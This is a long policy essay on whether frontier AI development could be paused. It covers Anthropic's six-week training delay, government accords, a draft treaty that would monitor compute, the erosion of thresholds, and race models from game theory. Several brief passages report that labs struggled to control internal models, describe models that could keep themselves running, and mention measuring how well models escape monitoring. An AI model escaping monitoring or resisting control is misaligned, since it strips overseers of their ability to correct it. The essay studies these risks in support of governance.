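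Six weeks is short, but Amodei called it "substantial" in an industry whose leaders are so close together. The delay did Anthropic no obvious harm with investors, since its shares rose 15.9% that day. That is encouraging for anyone who worries that competitive pressure makes even a small delay impossible, although the shares may have risen because of rumours over the preceding weekend, reported by Nolan, that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The company had also just raised $81 billion from its stock-market debut, so it could afford to wait.

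Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first, its benefits are large, and he thinks people can build it safely. He adds that he would stop if he no longer believed it could be built safely. He wants laws that slow frontier development, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The difference roughly indicates how much more restraint the company would accept if its rivals had to accept it too.

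OpenAI's leaders have also begun to ask for shared limits. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November Jakub Pachocki suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed that laboratories agree on a limit to how capable AI may become and put safeguards in place before each further step. OpenAI and its competitors would follow these rules together, and OpenAI has not stopped development while it waits for an answer.

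### Governments

Governments have so far asked AI companies to be careful but not told them to stop. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

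Britain has proposed something broader. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The government plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office says the compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. If countries took the principle of human control seriously, it could rule out AI that improves itself without human direction, but nobody has yet negotiated a text.

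Talks on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision, are further along but still slow. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat reports that experts have two years to draft the rules and that governments left open whether they would be legally binding. Even a strict treaty would limit only one military use of AI, and companies could still train stronger general models.

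### Which of these cases are restraint?

A case is genuine if the group could have had the technology, the technology offered a real advantage, and the group declined it for reasons other than cost or uselessness. The people who resigned pass all three tests, as does the screenwriters' agreement on a small scale. The decision to keep the cryptographic methods secret also passes, although the companies gave up only publication and still have the knowledge.

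The data-centre votes count as forgoing data centres, but not as forgoing AI. Companies that keep a powerful model for internal use have not forgone it. The open letters, the Manchester Compact and OpenAI's shared limits are requests for restraint, but nobody has yet given anything up because of them.

Anthropic's postponement comes closest to restraint in frontier development. The company could have begun training in November and had strong commercial reasons to, but it chose to wait, citing safety. It plans to start in January, however, so by Maas's definition this is a delay, as Asilomar was. The biologists of 1974 waited about seven months and rival laboratories joined them, whereas Anthropic has promised to wait six weeks and no other leading company has announced that it will join.

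## Could rivals check that others had stopped developing frontier AI?

Anthropic has promised not to start training its next model before January, but its competitors have no agreed way to check that it is waiting. Rivals who would stop only if the others did would need one. Inspectors have counted nerve-gas shells and measured enriched uranium, which are physical and have to be stored somewhere. An AI model is a file, and from outside, training one looks much like any other use of a large computer, so inspectors would have to start with the hardware.

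### What outsiders could see

Training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026). A site with 100,000 of them uses roughly 150 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use, so it needs power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Chip sales also leave records.

A handful of factories make virtually all advanced chips, and those factories depend on a few suppliers of fast memory and of the machines that print the circuits. New manufacturing processes have usually taken decades to mature, so a country could not quickly build a secret supply. Barnett thinks tracking new chips would be considerably easier than finding the ones already sold.

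The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world was running the equivalent of 12 to 16 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at the end of 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI used 20% to 30% of that computing power, and Google and Meta owned about a third, so inspectors with access to a few companies would see a large share. But by Barnett's figures, 120,000 chips, or 1% of the lower estimate, are enough to train a frontier model, so inspectors would have to find nearly all the chips in the world.

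The people with the skills to advance the frontier are also few, numbering only thousands or tens of thousands. A government that recruited the best of them for a secret project might reveal the project by doing so. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb.

None of this shows what a data centre is computing. A data centre running a model to answer the public's questions looks the same as one training that model's successor, and a company may do both in the same building. AI chips therefore fall into the same category as the drones and cyber weapons that Vaynman and Volpe found hard to limit.

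### An agreement, step by step

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty meant to solve this problem. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which favours a halt because its leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that aimed to include every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China stopped, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

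The treaty starts by setting two thresholds for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would ban training with more than 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for training with between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave anything smaller unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would forbid anyone to repeat work that was already public. Scher and colleagues set the upper limit this low out of caution, because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous.

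Members would then find the existing chips through purchase records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, and move them into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips from the factory onwards. Outside the monitored sites, nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s or their equivalent together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, running at half their top speed, would need roughly two to four years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

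Inspectors inside the data centres would check whether the chips were running existing models, which would stay legal, or training new ones. At first they would need constant physical access. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do much of this checking, but they are at an early stage of development, and a determined state might find ways to defeat them. As a last resort, Barnett describes states switching their chips off and letting a rival's inspectors confirm it. That would be easy to check, but it would also stop the chips' useful work.

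The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose models more capable or makes violations harder to detect. Narrow uses such as self-driving cars would be exempt. Members would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence, and inspectors would make sure permitted training runs used only approved methods.

Enforcement would begin with export controls, diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could disrupt the project, and Barnett says this might mean military force in extreme cases. The limits would last until researchers had a years-long record of solving the problems of controlling AI. Scher and colleagues think that could take decades.

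They acknowledge that the treaty would have drawbacks. The world would go without some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspectors might learn secrets, a risk that has prevented many other arms agreements. A government could also misuse its power to track chips and researchers. They reply that a superintelligence controlled by a handful of people would be a worse threat to freedom, but that will persuade only people who think such a system is likely soon. They also admit that governments don't yet want such a treaty, and suggest working toward it in stages, starting with each side being open about what it is doing.

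### How long a threshold would last

Algorithmic progress weakens any fixed compute threshold over time, because better methods let developers reach a given AI capability with less training compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today and that a ban starts at 10²⁴. The capability comes within the legal limit once the compute it needs has fallen by a factor of 100. If the need falls by a factor of *r* each year, the number of years this takes is

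t = log 100 / log r

The same calculation with 10,000 in place of 100 gives the time until the compute needed to train the capability falls below 10²², where nobody would be monitoring training.

| Efficiency gain per year | Years until it falls below 10²⁴ | Years until it falls below 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Members could keep lowering the limit, but each tenfold cut adds the same amount of time, about 1.3 years if the gain is sixfold a year. Each cut also brings many more harmless uses of computers under inspection.

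The calculation assumes a steady rate of progress, which is doubtful. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, one method saves almost no compute at 10²⁰ operations but cuts the amount needed to a quarter at 10²⁵. Where methods work this way, gains measured at the frontier overstate what somebody could achieve below the limit, so the ban would hold for longer. But progress sometimes comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

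### What the companies have disclosed

Two disclosures in late 2026 suggest that compute thresholds may weaken faster than their supporters assumed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, included figures that AI companies usually keep secret. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress.

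Anthropic's statement that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs is awkward for laws that use that figure as their threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said such a limit could miss capable models and that the company had recommended 10²⁵ since June. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the news really bad for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Someone replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

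The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would still cover these models unless training them took fewer than 10²⁴ operations, which seems unlikely. But its margin is smaller than it looked. If a frontier capability takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶, the times in the middle column of the table shrink to 3.1, 1.9 and 0.8 years.

The other disclosure came from OpenAI, which published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Loss is another way of expressing perplexity, and a lower loss means better predictions. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a report for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. According to Radar Digital, METR's range for the speedup is four to ten times, and progress on measures of what the models can do has not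 sped up as much.

That doesn't mean algorithmic progress is now seven times faster, because loss also falls when a company uses more compute. gw (2026) also points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining, so a backlog of improvements may have arrived at once. If so, the pace should drop again, but it would still be risky to set a threshold for a decade based on the average pace of the past few years.

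Limits based on loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed, might work better than limits on compute alone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks loss would be a much better measure because much of the recent acceleration came from using compute more efficiently. Kaplan objects that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on loss could therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

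Kaplan would rather combine tests of finished models with measures of how well those models can escape monitoring and how much of model development AI has automated. That would probably track danger better, but satellites can't measure any of it, so outsiders would need access to the companies' models and internal records.

### Why the limits reach research

If methods keep improving, people will eventually be able to develop a dangerous model on an ordinary home computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. They say they dislike restricting research but see no other way to make a long halt work. Barnett also thinks that a halt of more than a few months would need some restriction on research.

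Research is much harder to check than hardware. A new training method may begin as a few lines of mathematics, and inspectors can learn of it from interviews only if somebody discloses it. A government that refuses to let foreigners into its classified laboratories can't prove that they contain no AI programme, even if that is true. The Soviet Union hid a germ-weapons programme whose staff may have outnumbered all the people in the world who could do frontier AI research.

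Monitoring the chips would help, because researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

By this formula, if a treaty cut research compute to a tenth and the same people kept working, progress would continue at about 35% of its former pace. The exponents are guesses, but it still seems that a limit on experiments would slow the erosion of the threshold even if nobody could police ideas.

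However, the labour in the formula need not be human. Interviews and whistleblower programmes rely on people doing the research, but AI already does some of it at Anthropic. A government whose model could do research well would need to trust very few people with the secret.

### How governments could lose the option

In his paper, Barnett examines what could prevent governments from restraining AI later, even if they all wanted to. He also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and helped write the draft treaty, so he is describing obstacles to a plan he supports. He lists 15 ways governments could lose this option, in four groups, and rates five as almost impossible to reverse.

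| Group | Ways to lose the option | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Governments can't track existing chips or new production; states defeat the monitoring | None |
| Thresholds | Developers train across many small sites; methods improve; new approaches need far less compute or get more from a finished model; research limits fail | Better methods; new approaches |
| Dangerous models | Somebody builds one, releases one, or releases one that can keep itself running | All three |
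| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI; companies gain influence; states refuse inspection or won't enforce the rules; geopolitics changes | None |

The ratings are Barnett's own judgement, and he gives no probabilities. His technical ratings are convincing, because nobody can undo the discovery of a better training method. He is probably too hopeful about politics. He rates a refusal to accept inspectors as reversible, citing the nuclear treaties in which the superpowers accepted intrusive checks despite their distrust. But about four decades separated the Baruch Plan from the 1987 missile treaty. If frontier AI advances as quickly as the companies' figures suggest, a delay that long would be as bad as a permanent refusal.

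Barnett also says nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. He recommends modest steps that would keep a halt possible, such as requiring new chips to report their location, selling small customers remote access to data centres instead of chips, and keeping chip production concentrated. A government could take most of these steps without deciding whether it wants a halt.

### Training a model and running one

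The plan depends on stopping dangerous models before anyone trains them. Training may take 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run the finished model, so a government that wanted to stop people from running it would have to watch thousands of small computer rooms as well as a few enormous sites.

Deleting the model would not reassure rivals, because developers save many copies during ordinary training, spread over many machines, and Barnett says there is no known way to prove that all of them are gone. Inspectors could watch a company erase a file, as they could watch a country burn its last declared tonne of mustard gas, but they would not know whether the company had kept another copy.

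Scher and colleagues would let people keep using the models that existed when the treaty began, because they assumed none was catastrophically dangerous. They wrote in 2025, before reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had struggled to control some internal models. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to build a more harmful successor. If a company already has a model like that, a treaty signed now would have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them.

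Open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, make this problem much worse. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run them. The largest take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Once thousands of people have copies, no government can recall them all, and users can alter the model in ways the developer never intended. If only a few people had received it privately, the authorities might still stop it from spreading, though they could never be sure they had.

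A government can lift a mistaken ban on a model, but it can't undo a dangerous release. This is a good argument for caution about releasing the strongest models, but a weaker one against open-weight models in general, which let independent researchers study AI and keep a few companies from controlling it. Barnett himself would let people keep running existing models.

### Thresholds as filters, and partial checks

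Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are a poor way to govern AI because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Kaplan's figures support her argument. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year, but as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. A filter can still be useful if it misses a few models, while a ban meant to prevent superintelligence may fail completely if it misses one. Hooker's criticism is therefore a stronger objection to the draft treaty than to a law that only requires companies to report their largest training runs.

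Less ambitious checks may be enough to slow AI development. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company record everything its chips do, sort the work by whether it makes AI more capable, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. Companies would then move computing power from making AI more capable to serving customers and working on safety. In the paper's illustration, the share spent on the first falls from 64% to 19%. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on that share from January 2027 would delay by about a year the point at which AI rapidly improves itself. They think this would probably not be enough unless a stronger agreement followed.

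Counting all of a company's computing avoids one weakness of thresholds, because it includes training runs of any size. There is also a lot to count. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company has begun to publish how it divides its computing power and plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems.

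Such audits could still miss cheating. In a fuller version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic method would fail against a company trying to deceive the auditor, but they think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. Whether 6% is acceptable depends on what a cheat could do with it, as Coe and Vaynman's inequality implies. A company that hid that much of its computing during a one-year slowdown would gain a modest advantage. Under a ban meant to last for decades, the same share might eventually be enough to build the AI that the ban was meant to prevent. The audits would also cover only companies, not states, and Beijing would have little reason to trust an auditor hired by an American company.

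## Would competitors have reason to hold back?

Even a perfect audit would help only rivals who would stop if they knew the others had stopped. Whether frontier AI developers would do so depends on what each expects to gain by continuing and how likely it thinks a disaster is. A group that stops alone may still face a disaster caused by the others.

### Stopping alone

A community that goes without AI bears the loss itself. Its businesses may lose contracts, and its members do without a useful tool. The state still protects it, and outsiders still supply what it can't make. Going without AI protects it from some dangers but not others. The Lakewood rabbis worry about what chatbots do to the people who talk to them, and somebody who never talks to one avoids that harm. But an Amish village would suffer like any other place if someone used a model to design a new disease, and going without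 AI would not protect it from a system that nobody could control.

A company that stops developing advanced AI loses customers, staff and investors, and nobody compensates it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes growing agreement among American developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that no laboratory can slow down alone. Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that a rich company can afford a short delay. Anthropic's rivals are only months behind, so if it stopped for good, it would postpone a dangerous model by roughly those months, plus any time the rivals had been saving by copying it.

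If a state forgoes advanced AI, its whole population bears the loss, through lower growth and perhaps weaker defences. Small states can rely on an ally for protection, as Sweden did, but the United States and China have no ally that could protect them. An American halt would reduce the danger more than a halt by any other country, because American companies own so much of the world's computing power. Even so, Scher and colleagues thought the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

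Abstaining therefore protects much better against harms that come from using AI than against harms that come from its existence. Nixon could give up germ weapons unilaterally because doing so left America about as safe as before. A government that believes frontier AI could kill its citizens no matter who builds it needs its rivals to stop too.

### A game with a chance of disaster

A game with invented numbers shows when competitors might have reason to hold back. Two rivals each choose whether to race or hold back. If only one races, it gains 10 for taking the lead and the other loses 8 for falling behind. If both make the same choice, they stay level and score 0 for position. If either races, there is also a probability *p* of a disaster in which both lose 100.

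| Your choice | Rival's choice | Your expected result | If *p* is 5% | If *p* is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Hold back | 10 − 100*p* | 5 | −10 |
| Hold back | Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Race | Race | −100*p* | −5 | −20 |
| Hold back | Race | −8 − 100*p* | −13 | −28 |

At 5%, the two rivals face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 0 if the other holds back and −5 instead of −13 if the other races. Both therefore race and end up with −5 each, although each would have got 0 if both had held back.

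At a 20% chance of disaster, a side whose rival holds back does better to hold back as well, because racing alone would bring −10. If the rival races, racing is better, at −20 instead of −28. This is an assurance game, in which both sides may stop or both may race. Holding back becomes the better response to a rival who holds back once the chance of disaster exceeds 10%, the point at which the expected loss from a disaster equals the prize for leading.

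Each government acts on its own estimate of the risk, since nobody knows the true probability. If one government puts the risk at 20% and the other at 5%, the second will race, and the first, expecting this, will race as well. The same happens if both put it at 20% but each thinks the other puts it at 5%. Persuading one government that AI is dangerous is therefore not enough, and may change nothing until the other government learns that the first has been persuaded.

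Trust matters once both take the risk seriously. A side should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is greater than

8 / (100*p* − 2)

At a risk of 12%, a side needs to be 80% sure that its rival will hold back to hold back itself. At 20% it needs to be 44% sure, and at 50% only 17%. Fear of the technology can partly make up for distrust of the rival, but at any of these risk levels, a side that is certain its rival will race should race too.

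That last result assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger, but two hurried projects may well be more dangerous than one. If joining the race would raise the chance of disaster by more than eight percentage points, the extra danger outweighs the disadvantage of falling behind, and a side should hold back even while its rival races.

### Is it an arms race at all?

Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) made a similar argument when, by her account, people worried about AI mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it. Grace, who works at AI Impacts, compares three games. In an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs one unit and whoever has more takes the other side's ten units, so it is always better to build. In what she calls the suicide race, any building destroys everything both sides have, so nobody who understands the game builds, even if the other side does.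 The third game falls between these two. Building brings a 50% chance of destruction, and each player's best choice is to copy the other.

With Grace's payoffs, the arms race becomes an assurance game when the chance of destruction passes 45%, far above the 10% in the game above. Her threshold is higher because she treats destruction as only as bad as losing the race. She says the numbers are made up, but she wants to show that people who talk about a race have usually not asked which game they are in.

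Grace also built a spreadsheet in which two players divide their effort between making AI safe and making it capable. In one example, AI built without any safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival works only on capability. A player who works only on safety has no chance of finishing first, but half of that work also makes the rival's AI safer. She finds that the player should still go as slowly as possible, because making the likely winner's AI safer is worth more than an even chance of winning with an unsafe system.

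According to Grace, her friends reply that if there is any hope of surviving, it matters a great deal who ends up in control, and that the other side may have worse values, act more foolishly, or ignore the safety research. Grace doubts that foreign values would turn out so much worse, but she concedes that the question becomes complicated. The objection about safety research is stronger, because her example depends on the rival using that research. A company that publishes a method for monitoring its models can't make a competitor in a hurry spend money on it.

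Steven Byrnes, a researcher she quotes, thought regulation would fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like new technology, and that asking for it would make AI researchers see safety researchers as enemies. The second part of that prediction now looks wrong, since more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI development (Fortune, 2026). *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as hoping that voluntary slowdowns will "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". Such statements suggest an assurance game, but they can't prove it on their own, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also like everyone else to stop.

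Grace's argument is more convincing about what rivals should do than about what they will do. In her suicide race, spreading accurate information is enough to stop everyone, just as nobody needs a treaty against eating sand. But people can see that sand is bad to eat, while experts who have studied AI for years still disagree about whether it will destroy anything.

### Racing by cutting corners

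Rivals choose how carefully to build AI as well as whether to build it. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the first choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will be safe. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins.

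A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike each other. Suppose everyone can see that the leader is ahead in skill by Δ. The second team could still win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It will prefer to let the leader win as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, which means that the leader can afford a safety level of

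*s* = Δ / *e*

up to the maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 over a bitter enemy (*e* = 1), the leader can afford a safety level of only 0.2, so there is an 80% chance of disaster. If *e* is 0.4, the chance falls to 50%. If *e* is 0.2, the leader can be completely safe, because the second team barely minds losing.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that adding teams can also raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Their most surprising result is that the danger can grow as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, because teams that know they are closely matched have the most reason to cut corners.

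This suggests that openness may not calm a race. Companies that publish how capable their unreleased AI systems are may push a close competitor to hurry. The model doesn't show how competitors would respond to evidence that a rival has stopped, because none of its teams has the option of stopping.

### What waiting is worth

Waiting has value if people learn something in the meantime. Suppose a technology would bring benefits of 10 a year for ten years if it is safe and a permanent loss of 200 if it isn't, with a 10% chance that it isn't. Launching now is worth 70 on average. If another year of research would show whether the technology is safe, waiting is worth 81 on average, because society would give up one year's benefit but never launch the dangerous version.

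In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, model how a regulator should act when people learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by letting time pass. People learn faster by scaling up, but this can't be undone. Waiting is safer but delays the benefits. In the model, the firm knows more than the regulator, and it either bears less of the harm than society does or gets more than its share of the gains.

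They propose that the regulator cap how far the firm may scale up the technology in each period, and raise the cap as reassuring evidence arrives. They prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm privately learns. Roughly, a firm that cares too little about harm will usually scale up to the cap, so if even that firm goes slower, it probably sees a reason for caution that society would share. They also prove that, of the policies with this guarantee, theirs is the only one the regulator would never later want to change. That is an advantage over a fixed moratorium, which a government may abandon as soon as it becomes inconvenient. The waiting period that Amodei wants between models would be a crude version of such a cap.

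However, the model has one firm and one regulator, and no rival country. In the example above, suppose a rival launches during the year of waiting, and a disaster would hit both sides. The country that waited still faces the danger and has also given up a year's benefit, so waiting is now worth 61, less than the 70 from launching at once. A country may therefore be worse off if it adopts a speed limit alone, even though a limit that covers everyone can be very valuable.

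### Profits, weapons and cheap models

All these results depend on the size of the prize, which many people expect to be enormous. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examine whether AI that could do most human work would make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, fast enough to double output in less than three years. In their simplest calculation, hardware able to do one worker's job costs about $15,000, and the economy reaches that growth rate if people invest a fifth of what they produce. They put the chance of both widespread automation and such growth by the end of the century at about even.

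They also consider whether governments could prevent it. They argue that this would generally take lasting worldwide coordination, and perhaps control over many separate developers, because the incentives are strong and the cost of training keeps falling. In the game above, tripling the prize for leading from 10 to 30 raises the switch point from 10% to 30%, so the rivals would have to be much more frightened before either preferred to stop.

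But a technology that is hugely valuable to the world may not be as valuable to whoever develops it first. Most of the gains from electricity went to the people who used it. Grace also thinks economic forces are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. That delay came from neglect, however, which isn't happening with AI.

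Military uses of AI mostly make falling behind more harmful. For example, an intelligence agency could do a lot of damage if it alone knew of weaknesses like those Anthropic and OpenAI found in internet cryptography. If the harm from falling behind were 40 instead of 8, a state that put the risk of disaster at 20% would need to be 80% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself, instead of 44%. A government can therefore believe the warnings about AI and still race because it fears what a rival would do with a lead.

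Cheap open-weight models give companies another reason not to hold back. A company that stops improving its product will soon be selling something that customers can get almost free from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. These models also let more teams compete, including some that could never have trained a frontier model themselves.

### Chip controls

The United States has tried to widen its lead by limiting China's access to advanced chips. The best AI chip Chinese companies may buy, with a licence, is Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind. In November 2026 the Commerce Department also restricted the use of advanced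 chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power. Citing unnamed sources, The Business Times reported that Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost that access completely.

Chip controls could make restraint easier by lengthening the leading country's lead. A country with a two-year lead can stop for a year and still be ahead, which is impossible with a lead of six months. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a longer lead allows the leader to be safer.

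But they also make an agreement harder for the country that is behind to accept. The game assumes that two rivals who stop are level. If stopping now would leave China behind by 4, China would prefer racing alone to a joint halt until it put the risk at 14%. The United States, ahead by 4, should prefer the halt once it put the risk at 6%. The Baruch Plan ran into the same difficulty. If the country that is ahead wants a halt, it may have to offer something in return, such as chips or a share in the benefits, whereas export controls withhold chips.

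From Beijing's perspective, Amodei's proposal of September 2026 would require China to accept being behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the essay also urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) quotes the essay's warning that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world.

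### What Washington and Beijing have said

President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay appeared. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He accepted that there could be guardrails but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". In terms of the game, he thinks the prize is large and *p* is small, and racing is the sensible choice for someone who believes that.

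Congress has not agreed on an alternative. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted safety measures without giving up America's advantage over China, while Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, called for action to slow development. Neither gave details. Garekar (2026) judged in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that major safety laws or global cooperation were unlikely before a serious incident.

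Chinese officials also refused, although they see risks in AI. That same weekend the minister of state security published an essay listing six main risks, including a threat to the security of China's political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reported that a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered the American executives by saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. A government that fears for its survival has a reason to want limits on systems nobody can control. But the minister's list may mostly concern what Chinese citizens or foreign spies could do with AI, which is a reason to control AI at home but not to stop building it.

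The United States and China nevertheless agreed at a summit in September to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The two sides may not agree on what to call the subject. The White House announced that both would say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI". Bessent said the dialogue had started by 11 November, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

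On 19 November Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. He first said the agreement covered any military decision, and later that it covered "major" operations, which is a much weaker promise. He also said the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

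Neither leader wants a machine to start a war for him, so each gives up very little, which is probably why the agreement was possible. Armies likewise gave up very little when they renounced blinding lasers. The agreement limits one use of AI but does not restrict its development. It may still help build the trust that a larger agreement would need, if each side has some way to check that the other is complying.

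In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a much more demanding plan. The United States and China would agree on a "verified slowdown", so that progress that might otherwise take a year would take perhaps a decade. No official on either side has endorsed anything like it.

### The case against holding back

Holding back would also harm people. Amodei, who wants a slowdown, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, mostly from disease. If he is right, and delaying AI by a year delayed the cures by a year, 30 million more people might die.

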